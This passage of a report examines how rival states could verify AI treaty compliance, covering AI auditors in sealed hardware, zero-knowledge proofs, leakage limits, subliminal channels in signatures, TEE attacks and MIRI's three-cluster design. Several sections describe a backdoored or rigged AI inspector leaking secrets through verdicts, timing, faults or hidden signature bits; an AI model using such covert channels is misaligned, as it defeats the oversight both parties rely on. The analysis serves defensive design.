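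Before publishing its answer, the auditor sends the prover its verdict, the final value of the hash chain and the number of the question. The prover signs them to confirm that it showed this evidence and accepts that the auditor reached this conclusion. After receiving this signature, the auditor adds the text of the question, signs everything and issues a public certificate.

This order suits a company that wants proof of its cooperation, but under a treaty it would show the inspected state a "not compliant" verdict before the verifying state sees it. The inspected state could then refuse to sign and blame a technical fault. It would be better for the inspected state to sign the final chain value before it learns the verdict. Under the inspection plan, a missing signature could also count as a failed inspection.

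At the end of the session, the auditor writes a private report containing its reasoning and the full transcript. It encrypts the report so that only the prover can read it, and gives both parties a copy. A company might need the report to defend itself in court. A state would take a larger risk, because its rival would hold an encrypted description of its secret code and could keep it until someone found a way to break the encryption. Giving the rival only a hash of the report would still prevent later changes without handing over the contents.

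The auditor has no long-term memory, and shutting down the TEE discards its keys and notes. Deletion is less certain on graphics chips. Shumailov and colleagues found that graphics chips with TEE features had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained, so operators had to cut the power.

Each of Rowstron's audits covered five broad questions about one collection of code. An audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, and the system spent nearly all of that time waiting for the AI model.

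### Proving the answer with mathematics

The procedure so far depends on a chip that both states must trust. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that dependence. The inspected state would run the computation on its own machines and send the result with a proof that it had followed the agreed steps. The verifying state would then check the proof without seeing the secret input.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for AI models without anyone having to trust a chip maker. The prover rewrites the whole computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then sends random challenges that a cheating prover has almost no chance of answering correctly. Much of a model's work is adding up long lists of products, so a typical claim is that a billion terms add up to a certain total. In a method called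 sumcheck, each challenge halves the number of terms, so about 30 rounds reduce a billion terms to a single value that the verifier can check.

Two states could use a zero-knowledge proof to show directly that the secret code satisfies the human-approval rule. They would first have to express the rule as equations, which is hard because ordinary language is vague. They could easily define a narrow condition, such as that the function `start_training` never runs unless `check_approval` has succeeded. But a developer could satisfy that condition and still start training through a general-purpose tool for launching jobs, or through a function with another name. Each repair to the definition leaves room for another workaround. Rowstron uses an AI auditor because zero-knowledge proofs suit precise mathematical conditions, not loosely defined properties of code.

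The other approach is to prove that the agreed AI inspector read the committed files and answered "compliant". The equations then describe the model's arithmetic, and the rule stays in the prompt in ordinary language. The files never leave the inspected state, and nobody needs a sealed environment. The proof would show what the inspector answered, but the answer could still be wrong.

This was impractical until recently. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip proved about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and checking a proof took about 17 seconds. The proofs needed roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running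 the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model; FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

At that speed, computing time alone would not rule out a treaty inspection. A million lines of code come to perhaps 10 million tokens, which one chip could process in about 25 hours and a hundred chips in 15 minutes. But FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, or about a hundred lines, so an inspector using it could not follow an approval check from the scheduler through several other files. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of the same name that handles 16,384 tokens, but with a smaller model of 32 billion parameters, and its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself.

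These systems also don't hide what an inspection needs to keep secret. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but the checker needs the prompt and the reply. In an inspection, both states would know the weights, and the prompt would contain the secret code. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. The mathematics allows a prover to hide any part of the input, so somebody could build a system that hides the code.

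*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also objects that existing proofs cover a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services run a version that rounds differently. In Solberg's tests on one model, the most likely next token was the same in both versions only 86.3 percent of the time. This mismatch is a serious problem for customers who want to know which model answered them, but it matters much less for an inspection, because the states could adopt the whole-number version as their inspector and test that.

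Song's own system covers the version that actually runs and hides prompts, but it checks only random samples of the work. At the default settings, a cheat could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. An inspection would need far stricter settings, because changing the last word of the reply could reverse the verdict.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one step of fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. If that ratio held for a 30-day training run, the proof would take about 80 years on the same chips. Proving is slow partly because the proof must account for every intermediate value, and a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters involves about 2.9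 terabytes of memory in total.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this overhead by proving that the finished model performs as claimed on inputs that the auditor chooses. Its timings were added up from separate tests of each operation on synthetic data. Neither kind of proof would show whether a human had approved the run.

### Computing on data that neither side can read

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is another way to avoid needing a shared trusted chip. Several parties compute a result from their combined secrets, and each learns only the result. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both target. Each writes its customers' age groups as a row of ones and zeros, and a small circuit counts the positions where both have a one. One company encrypts its row and every part of the circuit. The other obtains the keys for its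 own row without revealing that row, then runs the encrypted circuit to get an encrypted total. The first company helps it decrypt the total.

MPC is attractive for a treaty because the verifying state can keep a secret too, such as a test for knowledge of biological weapons. But the overhead grows with the size of the circuit, and an AI inspector would be an enormous circuit. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to the data that the parties have to exchange throughout the computation. As with zero-knowledge proofs, if a rule is vague, the parties must either define it exactly or run the whole AI model as a circuit.

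Combining methods may work better than using any one alone. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check whether any two connected points in a colored network shared a color. It was right only 35 percent of the time, but it could write a correct program for the task more often than that. An AI inspector could likewise work out the exact conditions the secret code must satisfy, and cryptography or a simple program could then check them.

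### If the cryptography weakens

All of these designs need hashes and signatures, and nobody has proved that either is unbreakable. Confidence in them comes mainly from years of failed attacks, so an unexpected advance by mathematicians or AI could undermine them. Sable and FlashProve, both from November 2026, still rely on standard hash functions, which suggests that their builders consider those functions sound. Signatures may be weaker, because Rowstron's protocol uses a type based on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. Xia and colleagues describe proof systems built on hashes as plausibly safe against such computers.

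If the hash function were broken, the inspected state could prepare a compliant file and a non-compliant one with the same hash, then submit the compliant one and run the other. If the signature scheme were broken, either state could forge a certificate. The states could replace a weak method before the next inspection if the treaty allowed it. They could also protect old commitments by hashing the same files again with a stronger function while the original one was still secure.

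## How much a yes-or-no answer can give away

The last step of an inspection lets only agreed answers out of the sealed environment, so the number of possible answers limits what the verifying state can learn from them. The limit holds even if someone has rigged the AI inspector. However, it covers only the answers, not the signatures, delays and breakdowns that a real inspection also produces.

### Counting the possible answers

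Suppose the verifying state receives K answers, each with A permitted values. One answer can take A values, two answers can form A × A combinations, and K answers can form A^K. Each bit distinguishes between two possibilities, so the maximum leak is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations:

maximum leak = log₂(A^K) = K × log₂(A) bits

Ten yes-or-no answers can arrive in 1,024 different sequences, so they reveal at most ten bits.

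The limit stays the same even if the verifying state chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. Any such strategy amounts to a fixed set of instructions ("if yes, ask this next; if no, ask that"), so the answers alone determine which questions are asked. Mestel (2019) proved in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that the leak in a deterministic system depends only on the largest number of different outputs an observer could see while following one strategy. Randomness in the inspector's answers cannot raise the limit.

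In the measure Mestel uses, a one-bit leak can at most double the observer's chance of guessing a secret, averaged over the possible answers. If the question is whether a random 256-bit key equals one particular number, a "yes" gives away the whole key, but the chance of a "yes" is about 1 in 10^77.

Rowstron applies the formula to his own protocol. Each of the four permitted replies carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. He concludes that nobody could reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key this way. The argument is convincing for weights, since a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits and would take 200 billion sessions to extract.

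The conclusion holds for a key only within one session. Three sessions could carry 240 bits, and an ordinary computer could try the 65,536 remaining possibilities almost instantly. Four sessions could carry 320 bits, more than the whole key. A query budget therefore has to cover a long period, such as a year, and include every repeated session and retry. It should also count questions from the verifying state's allies, who could pool their answers. The inspected state can make leaked key bits useless by replacing its keys after each session, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked discovery about how to train models.

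A tight limit on questions also restricts honest inspectors. Rowstron's audits used between 23 and 54 questions for each collection of research code, and 7 of the 21 audits used more than 40. An AI developer's code would be much larger.

Ending the session at the first "not compliant" allows many questions while revealing little. Forty yes-or-no questions then have only 41 possible outcomes, because the violation turns up at one of the 40 questions or not at all, so the answers can reveal at most 5.4 bits instead of 40. Mestel showed that in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the leak grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only with its logarithm, and he regards logarithmic growth as safe. But the verifying state learns of only one violation per session.

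### Extracting a secret one question at a time

Even if a filter passes only permitted answers, the verifying state can ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron points out that a secret of L bits takes L such questions. If the filter permits four values, the state can extract the key faster by telling the inspector to use each value as a code for two bits.

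Numbers are just as easy to extract. Suppose a state wants to know the size of a rival's model, which it believes has fewer than a trillion parameters. It asks whether the model has more than 500 billion, then halves the remaining range with each further question. After 20 questions it knows the size to within about a million parameters. Every reply is "true" or "false", so the filter blocks none of them.

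Cutting the permitted values from four to two only halves the limit, and the verifying state would still learn 40 facts of its choice. Approving questions in advance removes that choice. If the signed inspection plan contains only the question about unapproved training runs, an honest inspector never answers a question about a model's size. Rowstron mentions approval as an optional extension to his protocol, but it seems essential between rival states.

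The approval has to cover the files as well as the question's wording. If the verifying state could run the same question on each of 40,000 files, it would get 40,000 answers and perhaps a rough map of the developer's training software. Running it on two versions of the code that differ by one line could reveal what that line does. An innocent-looking definition of "training run" could also make the answer depend on whether the code uses a particular technique. The inspected state can look for such tricks by running the proposed question on its own code before it signs.

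Approving questions in advance prevents the verifying state from asking follow-up questions, which were useful in Rowstron's tests. When he audited his own system, the verifier's AI needed five to ten simpler questions to answer each complex one, and it chose them based on earlier replies. Two states could keep this method by moving the AI that asks the questions into the sealed environment. It could then ask any number of questions, and only the final verdict would leave. Both states would have to agree on that AI too.

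Refusing a question can also reveal something. If a state accepts questions about nine training techniques and rejects one about a tenth, its rival will infer that the state uses the tenth. It would be safer to exclude the whole subject of training techniques before anyone proposes particular questions.

### Why a count of bits does not measure harm

Suppose a treaty bans a training technique and the inspector has to report whether a developer uses it. A truthful "yes" is only one bit, but it may be the secret itself. A competitor learns from it that the technique works well enough for a leading developer to rely on, which could save months of failed experiments. By contrast, 80 bits of a random 256-bit key are useless on their own, because nobody can guess the other 176.

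Averages can be just as misleading. Mestel repeats an example of a system that gives an attacker the entire secret in one attempt out of eight and otherwise reveals nothing. This sounds fairly safe by the usual average, because seven-eighths of the secret remains hidden.

A gain function can describe the harm better, by giving each guess a value between 0 and 1 that depends on what the secret is. Whatever the function, a one-bit answer can at most double the expected gain. Doubling a 1 in 10^77 chance of guessing the key makes no practical difference. But if a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to use X or not, its best guess has a 50% chance of being right, and a one-bit answer can raise that to 100%.

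*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a leakage budget in a commercial setting, where people use cloud AI services without uploading their private documents. A ledger deducts an amount from the budget for each answer. In one configuration, the median deduction was 10 nats, or about 14 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems averaged 52 to 72 nats. A budget of 16 nats had little effect on ordinary answers but ruled out all the mathematics solutions. The deduction is only an upper bound on what an answer reveals, not a measurement of it, so the paper recommends setting the budget according to the risk the user accepts.

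Two states could likewise set separate budgets for different subjects. They might allow dozens of questions a year about approval procedures but only one about training methods, or none.

### Hidden messages in a signature

The verifying state needs a signature to know that the answer is genuine, but a signature is hundreds of bits long, which leaves room for hidden information. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered this danger while examining a scheme much like a one-bit inspection. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

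*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a plan to use giant trucks to move 100 missiles at random among a field of silos. In each silo, a Soviet sensor would detect whether a missile was present, sign that one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. But if the sensor could secretly send ten more bits, the Soviet Union could locate the missiles, because ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,024 silos.

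The signature could hide extra bits. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. A rigged device can try random numbers until the signature contains the ten bits it is meant to send, in a position agreed with the recipient. This takes about a thousand attempts. The Americans could confirm that the message contained one bit and that the signature was valid, but these checks would not reveal the hidden bits.

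*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how to hide far more data in two signature schemes of the time. A mathematician broke one of the schemes within a week of the presentation, but this did not affect the general idea. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits per signature. At that rate, the signatures on two compliance bits could carry a 256-bit key.

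Nobody ever used the silo scheme. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons said cost was the reason, and the US National Security Agency thought the trick would have been easy to prevent. One reader doubted that Simmons had remembered the treaty background correctly, but the mathematics does not depend on that background.

Anderson's remedy is a completely deterministic signature scheme, such as a suitable form of RSA, which leaves the device no random number to choose. The signatures in Rowstron's protocol are also deterministic if the software follows the standard. But an outsider without the private key can't tell whether the software did, because a signature made with a specially chosen number passes the same check.

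Any other variable field in the message can also carry hidden information. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes MIRI's design for use between rival states. Its monitoring devices do not send timestamps, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. Each state records the arrival time itself.

### The log that accompanies the answer

The encrypted report that Rowstron's auditor gives to both parties is much larger than its answers. It includes a log of everything the auditor read, and in his tests the auditor made between 204 and 1,228 requests for data per audit. A one-megabyte log would hold 8 million bits, 100,000 times the 80-bit limit on the answers, so the verifying state could learn far more than 80 bits if it broke the encryption. Even without breaking it, the state could estimate from the log's length how much the auditor had read.

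In MIRI's design, confidential records never leave the inspected state's facility, even in encrypted form, because the sealed environment is on the same site. The inspected state could later destroy the records, and the verifying state would then have hashes but nothing to compare them with. But the verifying state gives up little compared with Rowstron's arrangement, in which it could not read the encrypted log without the inspected state's key.

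### Signals in false alarms, faults and delays

A rigged inspector could send a message through the compliance bit. Suppose someone has secretly trained the model to answer "not compliant" whenever the code uses technique X. The verifying state, which knows about the trick, learns from that answer that its rival uses X. The leak stays within the one-bit limit, but it reveals something the inspected state never agreed to disclose. The inspected state may later prove that it obeyed the treaty, but it can't take the information back.

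An inspection that breaks down and gives no answer can also convey information. If each of 40 inspections can end in "compliant", "not compliant" or no answer, the limit rises from 40 bits to 40 × log₂(3), or about 63 bits. In MIRI's design, several computers must agree before any result is released. A computer supplied by the verifying state could therefore send a signal by deliberately giving a wrong result, which would make the comparison fail and block the answer.

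*Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes a related weakness in devices such as smart cards. An attacker causes a temporary fault and notes whether the device still produces a correct answer. Suppose the fault spoils a step that affects the result only when a certain bit of the key is 1. A correct answer then shows that the bit is 0. The attack works even if the device checks its result and withholds a wrong one, because a withheld answer shows that the bit is 1.

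The time an answer takes can reveal information even if nobody has rigged the inspector. In Rowstron's test on his own code, the auditor took 16 seconds and two data requests to check whether a particular folder existed, but 126 seconds and 13 requests to judge whether the code had a clear structure. A rigged inspector could leak more by choosing when to answer. If it can answer at any second within an hour, the timing alone can carry nearly 12 bits. Rowstron expects varying internet delays to hide small differences, but they would not hide a deliberate wait of several minutes, and a state would run the model offline.

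### What the remedies cost

Releasing every answer after the same interval keeps the timing from revealing information. With the 20-minute interval that Rowstron suggests, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours if asked one after another, whereas the longest of his complete audits took about an hour and a half. For a treaty inspection with one question, even a fixed wait of a day would cause little inconvenience. The states would still need a rule for inspections that take longer than the fixed wait. Counting them as "not compliant" would cause false alarms about large codebases.

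MIRI also considers releasing messages in batches or at random times. Random delays only partly hide a signal, because an observer can average them out over many inspections. Batches at fixed dates hide more, especially if the states combine the answers, since one verdict on 12 sites reveals at most one bit instead of 12. But the verifying state then doesn't know which site failed, and it may learn of the violation too late. With quarterly batches, an unapproved training run of 30 days could finish two months before anyone reported it.

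The inspected state can also recompute every output before it leaves and stop anything that differs from its own result. In MIRI's design, the state does this for the hashes as well as the verdicts. The results must match exactly, which is difficult with AI models because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. These small differences could change a word early in an inspector's reasoning and lead to a different verdict. To repeat the calculation exactly, the states would have to record the type of chip, the model weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests ran together. Even then, recomputation shows only that the agreed model gave this answer. If the model contains a backdoor, both copies will produce the same false alarm.

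A majority vote among inspectors from different developers offers some protection against a backdoor. With five inspectors, a conspirator would have to corrupt three to be sure of controlling the result. The individual votes must stay inside the sealed environment, because publishing them would release up to five bits instead of one. The states would also have to examine five models, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

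Voting also helps with deliberate faults. MIRI's design uses at least three computers, one trusted by each state and one trusted by a third party. All of them must agree, so any one can send a signal by blocking the answer. A two-out-of-three rule would prevent this, but then even if the computer that the inspected state trusts did not agree, the other two could still release information.

Some faults will happen by accident, so MIRI's design calls for a fault budget, an agreed rate of failures above which the states investigate. It counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit, but the verifying state also sees when the fault happens. Suppose a treaty requires weekly inspections and tolerates two faults a year. That allows 1,379 patterns of faults: one with no faults, 52 with one and 1,326 with two. The choice of pattern can carry 10.4 bits, enough to pick out one silo in a field of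 1,000.

A lower fault budget would reduce leakage but lead to more investigations of ordinary breakdowns, and each investigation may expose more of the code than the original answer did. MIRI's design does not specify how much leakage from failures and retries the states should accept. MIRI warns that even a few bits could matter, because the computers in the sealed environment have access to model weights, training data and customers' data.

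## Building a sealed computer that rival states can both rely on

The limits on leakage hold only if nothing except the agreed answer can leave the sealed environment. The verifying state also needs to know that the answer came from the agreed AI inspector. Commercial processors already offer both assurances to companies that rent computers, but those companies have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical possession of the machine. To reduce the need for that trust, MIRI proposes that rival states use several computers that check each other, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that they put the computer in a building that both states guard.

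### How a trusted execution environment works

A processor keeps most of its data on separate memory chips, and the owner of the machine can normally read everything on them. To prevent this, a TEE's processor stops other software from reading the protected region of memory, and it encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that the owner can still see which parts of the memory the program uses, but not what they contain.

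Attestation depends on another key, unique to each chip and built into it. The manufacturer certifies that the key used for signing belongs to a genuine chip. The hardware signs a running record, to which the processor adds a hash of each layer of software as the machine starts.

The record has to cover everything that could affect the answer. If it covers the AI inspector's program and weights but not a settings file that contains the prompt, the inspected state could weaken the prompt without changing the attestation. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chip company AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. This limit applies even to a complete record.

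Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, so ordinary programs can run inside. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out these newer TEEs. In its confidential mode, Nvidia's H100 chip can work over an encrypted link with a processor that has one of these TEEs.

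A capable inspector would need several of these chips. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of a standard H100. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) reported that Nvidia was advertising confidential computing at close to normal speed across large clusters of its next generation of chips. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* considered existing systems generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An inspector might not need to be that large.

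### Whom the states would have to trust

According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the user of an AMD processor has to trust that:

- AMD put no backdoor in the chip
- AMD keeps its master keys secure
- the software built into the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws
- AMD's online service supplies genuine certificates
- whoever hosts the machine does not attack it physically

A bank renting a server can reasonably accept these assumptions, but between rival states the ones about the manufacturer favor its home country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Gloria Z points out that anyone who could use a manufacturer's certifying keys could produce a valid attestation for any software, without having the chip. If the United States were inspected, China would have to believe that Washington had not obtained those keys. If China were inspected, it would have to believe that an American chip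 reading its secret code had no hidden way to send the code out.

Examining the chips would not prove that they have no backdoors. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip, so a state could examine only a sample. If one of a hundred chips had a backdoor and inspectors destroyed ten at random to examine them, they would have a 10 percent chance of picking that chip, and even then they might miss the backdoor. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

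Publishing chip designs would help somewhat. Gloria Z lists several projects that develop open designs for security chips, and some of these chips are already in commercial laptops. But an open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Older, simpler chips are easier to check, because engineers can reliably image a single-layer chip with large features. Two states could also make such chips together in an older factory. These chips, like the Apple IIe's processor, could control the output but not run an AI inspector.

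### What researchers did with physical access

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server defeat its TEE by attaching a device to the memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key they could sign an attestation for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, and they extracted a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

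The risk to an inspection depends on who hosts the machine. If the inspected state hosts it, that state could forge a signed "compliant" result without running the inspector. It could also read any secret tests the verifying state loaded. If the verifying state hosts the machine, it could read the inspected state's code. So neither state can safely let the other keep an unguarded TEE, however good the inspection software is.

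The manufacturers do not regard this as a defect they have to fix. In the security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that its TEEs are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type, as it had said about WireTap and Battering RAM. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release mitigations.

Chuang and colleagues report that a software update could not fix current Intel processors. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, which gives an observer patterns to study. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected better against this, but the company gave up some of that protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. An AI inspector of useful size needs the larger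 memory, so it could not use the older design.

*AMD SEV-SNP* takes the attacks as confirmation that the promised protection should not cover physical attacks. That makes sense for cloud customers, who can choose a provider with no motive to attack its own machines. Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that each processor is in a known, secure datacenter. Rival states would first have to create a provider with no motive to attack the machines.

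Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes researchers extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. In April 2026, Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) to research showing that a malicious host could infer data from a protected virtual machine by watching parts of the processor that the virtual machine shares with other programs. Intel said developers can prevent this by following its guidelines when they write the protected software. That may be difficult for an AI inspector, because it decides what to open next based on what it has just read.

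Gloria Z thinks the security flaws are numerous but fixable, and is more worried about the keys that manufacturers control. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concluded that attestations from trusted chips are unlikely to be enough on their own when an adversary controls the datacenter.

### Three computers that must agree

Nuclear engineers tried for thirty years to develop a chip that both states could trust, without success. Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes a design that doesn't need one, and published it in July 2026 as a working draft, asking experts to find its faults. The design would place three small computer clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, in a sealed environment inside the inspected state's datacenter. The clusters would come from separate supply chains, use different hardware and software, and receive identical inputs. All three would have to agree before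 anything could leave the sealed environment.

If the verifying state has set its cluster to send out part of the secret code, the cluster's output won't match the others, and the system will block it. If the inspected state has set its cluster to output "compliant" whatever the code contains, and the code breaks the rule, the verifying state's cluster will output "not compliant", and the disagreement will lead to an investigation. A dishonest state can therefore stop the system from giving an answer, but it can't choose the answer. Two clusters would be enough for this, but the third gives an attacker one more system to defeat and investigators another result to compare.

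Even if the outputs match, information could escape through the cables and lasers that carry them. The design controls these with optical parts simple enough for both states to inspect.

The verifying state has to send requests into the sealed environment, for example to name the records it wants checked. An ordinary network connection carries data both ways and could let data out, so the design uses a one-way optical link, or data diode. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light detector. An optical isolator between them blocks light that travels backward. The inspected state also monitors the fiber on both sides of the isolator, where any backward signal would reveal an attempt to get data out.

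A fiber splitter copies a signal. In the simplest type, the glass cores of two fibers touch, so some of the light passes from one into the other. The splitter has no chip or software that could hide a backdoor, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Splitters deliver the same inputs to all three clusters and give each state a copy of all the outputs. If either state doubts a splitter, it can have the part replaced and take the original to a laboratory.

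The light may carry information that a copy of the bits does not reveal. A rigged transmitter could send the right bits while slightly changing the light's wavelength or the timing of its pulses, and the recipient could read a second message from those changes. The inspected state's equipment removes this message by converting the light into an electrical signal, recovering the bits and sending them on with its own laser. The same equipment would apply the delays and batching that help to obscure any message sent through the timing.

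However, this gives the inspected state control of the last device before the exit, where it could change "not compliant" to "compliant". Another splitter therefore returns a copy of the new signal to the verifying state's cluster, which compares the copy with the answer it sent. If they differ, the cluster needs a way to raise the alarm that the inspected state can't block. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems for the design's network monitors, which rely on similar cross-checks. A signature on the answer would also expose the change, but it could bring back the hidden messages that Simmons discovered.

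### A small controller and a fast processor

Each state still has to secure its own cluster, which is difficult because the chips that can run a large AI model are too complex to check. A state may even have bought them from its rival. Cankaya divides the work between a small controller that the state trusts and fast, untrusted commercial processors.

The controller handles only simple tasks, such as comparing two strings of bits or confirming that both states have signed a program before it runs. Engineers could build it with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure after manufacture. The controller's logic could be simple enough for them to prove mathematically that it does what they intended.

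Suppose the inspected state claims that a model produced a certain result from given inputs. The controller passes the model and inputs to the fast processor but withholds the claimed result, then compares the processor's output with it. A rigged processor that knew the claimed result could simply repeat it, but without that knowledge it can match the result only by doing the calculation.

This works less well for an AI inspector's verdict, because a rigged processor can answer "compliant" without reading anything and will often be right. The controllers could instead compare the inspector's full reasoning, then discard everything except the verdict. A processor that skipped the work would be very unlikely to guess thousands of words exactly. But the three clusters would then have to produce identical text on different hardware, despite small rounding differences between chips. Cankaya cites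 Verde, a system that got exactly matching results from several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the calculations. Those chips all came from one manufacturer, so the test did not cover the variety of hardware this design needs.

### Guarding the three clusters

The verifying state's cluster would stand in the inspected state's building, where that state could try to tamper with it. Cankaya assumes that, in addition to tamper-evident seals, cameras, sensors or guards of varied backgrounds would watch the equipment. The inspectors would also check randomly chosen parts from time to time.

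The design relies on deterrence and assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. If each attempt carried a 10 percent risk of discovery, ten attempts would carry about a 65 percent risk of at least one discovery. Cankaya acknowledges that attackers could first practice on a copy of the system at home and then use only the methods that worked reliably.

Deterrence probably protects the verifying state better than the inspected state, because a false "compliant" result helps a cheater only until it is discovered, while a leak can't be undone. A state might accept being caught if it obtained a rival's most valuable model.

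Cankaya also raises open practical questions about how each state can install its cluster securely, which device should feed in the files, and how to supply electricity. The power supply matters because power lines are one of the fastest ways for data to leak out of a building.

Engineers have tested some of the ideas separately. TrustGuard, a Princeton project, uses a small device that checks a processor's work before releasing the output. The team tested the design in simulation and built a prototype of the device on an FPGA, using only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Another prototype, SAFER PATH, spread programs across 30 processor cores to guard against sabotaged chips, but the cores were identical and shared one FPGA. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long compared the outputs of redundant computers, mainly to catch accidental faults. Nobody has built the whole MIRI system, so its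 resistance to a determined state is untested.

### A datacenter that both states guard

Harack and colleagues propose moving the inspection to a separate datacenter, preferably in a third country. An international institution or the host country would run it. The verifying and inspected states would both check the building and its equipment, then monitor them continuously. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both states agreed.

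For the human-approval rule, an inspection there might go as follows:

1. The inspected state makes commitments to its files at home, then sends encrypted copies to the neutral datacenter. If the site has no outside connection, couriers deliver the files and the decryption keys separately.
2. Both states review the inspection software. The verifying state can keep the content of some tests secret.
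3. The computers check the files against the commitments and run the inspection in confidential mode, so that neither state can read the other's data.
4. Both states receive the result, and the datacenter deletes the files.

The datacenter could also encrypt all outgoing data with keys from both states, so that neither could read a stolen copy alone. As a last resort, each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack on the building.

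Harack and colleagues also consider calling in human experts when the automated inspection gives an unclear answer. Each expert could send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. Because the experts would remember what they saw, they might have to avoid jobs with governments and AI companies for years afterward. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues regard as unworkable in most situations.

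The neutral site prevents either state from working on the machine undisturbed in its own building, but the inspected state has to let an encrypted copy of its code leave the country. That carries the same risk as Rowstron's encrypted report, and MIRI's design avoids it.

The two proposals also differ in which chips they trust. The neutral datacenter uses confidential computing, so both states have to rely on the same processors. Harack and colleagues published the idea about three months before Intel's announcement on TEE.fail, but they had already noted that Nvidia's H100 was not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and they proposed monitoring the hardware. The 2025 attacks make that monitoring more important but do not rule out the site, because *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install a device on the machine.

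Guards can't detect a backdoor that was in the chip when it arrived. If the site has no outside connection, the backdoor would have little chance to leak the code, but it could still change the verdict. Disconnecting the site makes it harder for the two governments to monitor it from home. Their sensors have to send some information out, and each government would need to check that nobody had tampered with the sensors.

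The host country could still seize the building by force, and Harack and colleagues doubt that any civilian AI datacenter could yet withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. They expect reaching that standard to take years.

A combined design could place MIRI's three clusters inside the neutral building. Neither state would then have to leave its computer under its rival's control or trust a shared chip. Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for network equipment, in which devices from each state and a third party raise an alarm if their results differ. But the inspected state would still have to send its code to the building. Cankaya is undecided between a sealed environment in every datacenter and a few shared ones. More sites create more places where something could leak, while shared sites need a secure way to move the files.

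### Cost, time and testing

Only the single-TEE option has measured costs, which come from the commercial-style audits in *Attestable Audits*. The figures for the other two options are targets or estimates.

| Option | Cost | Time to build | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
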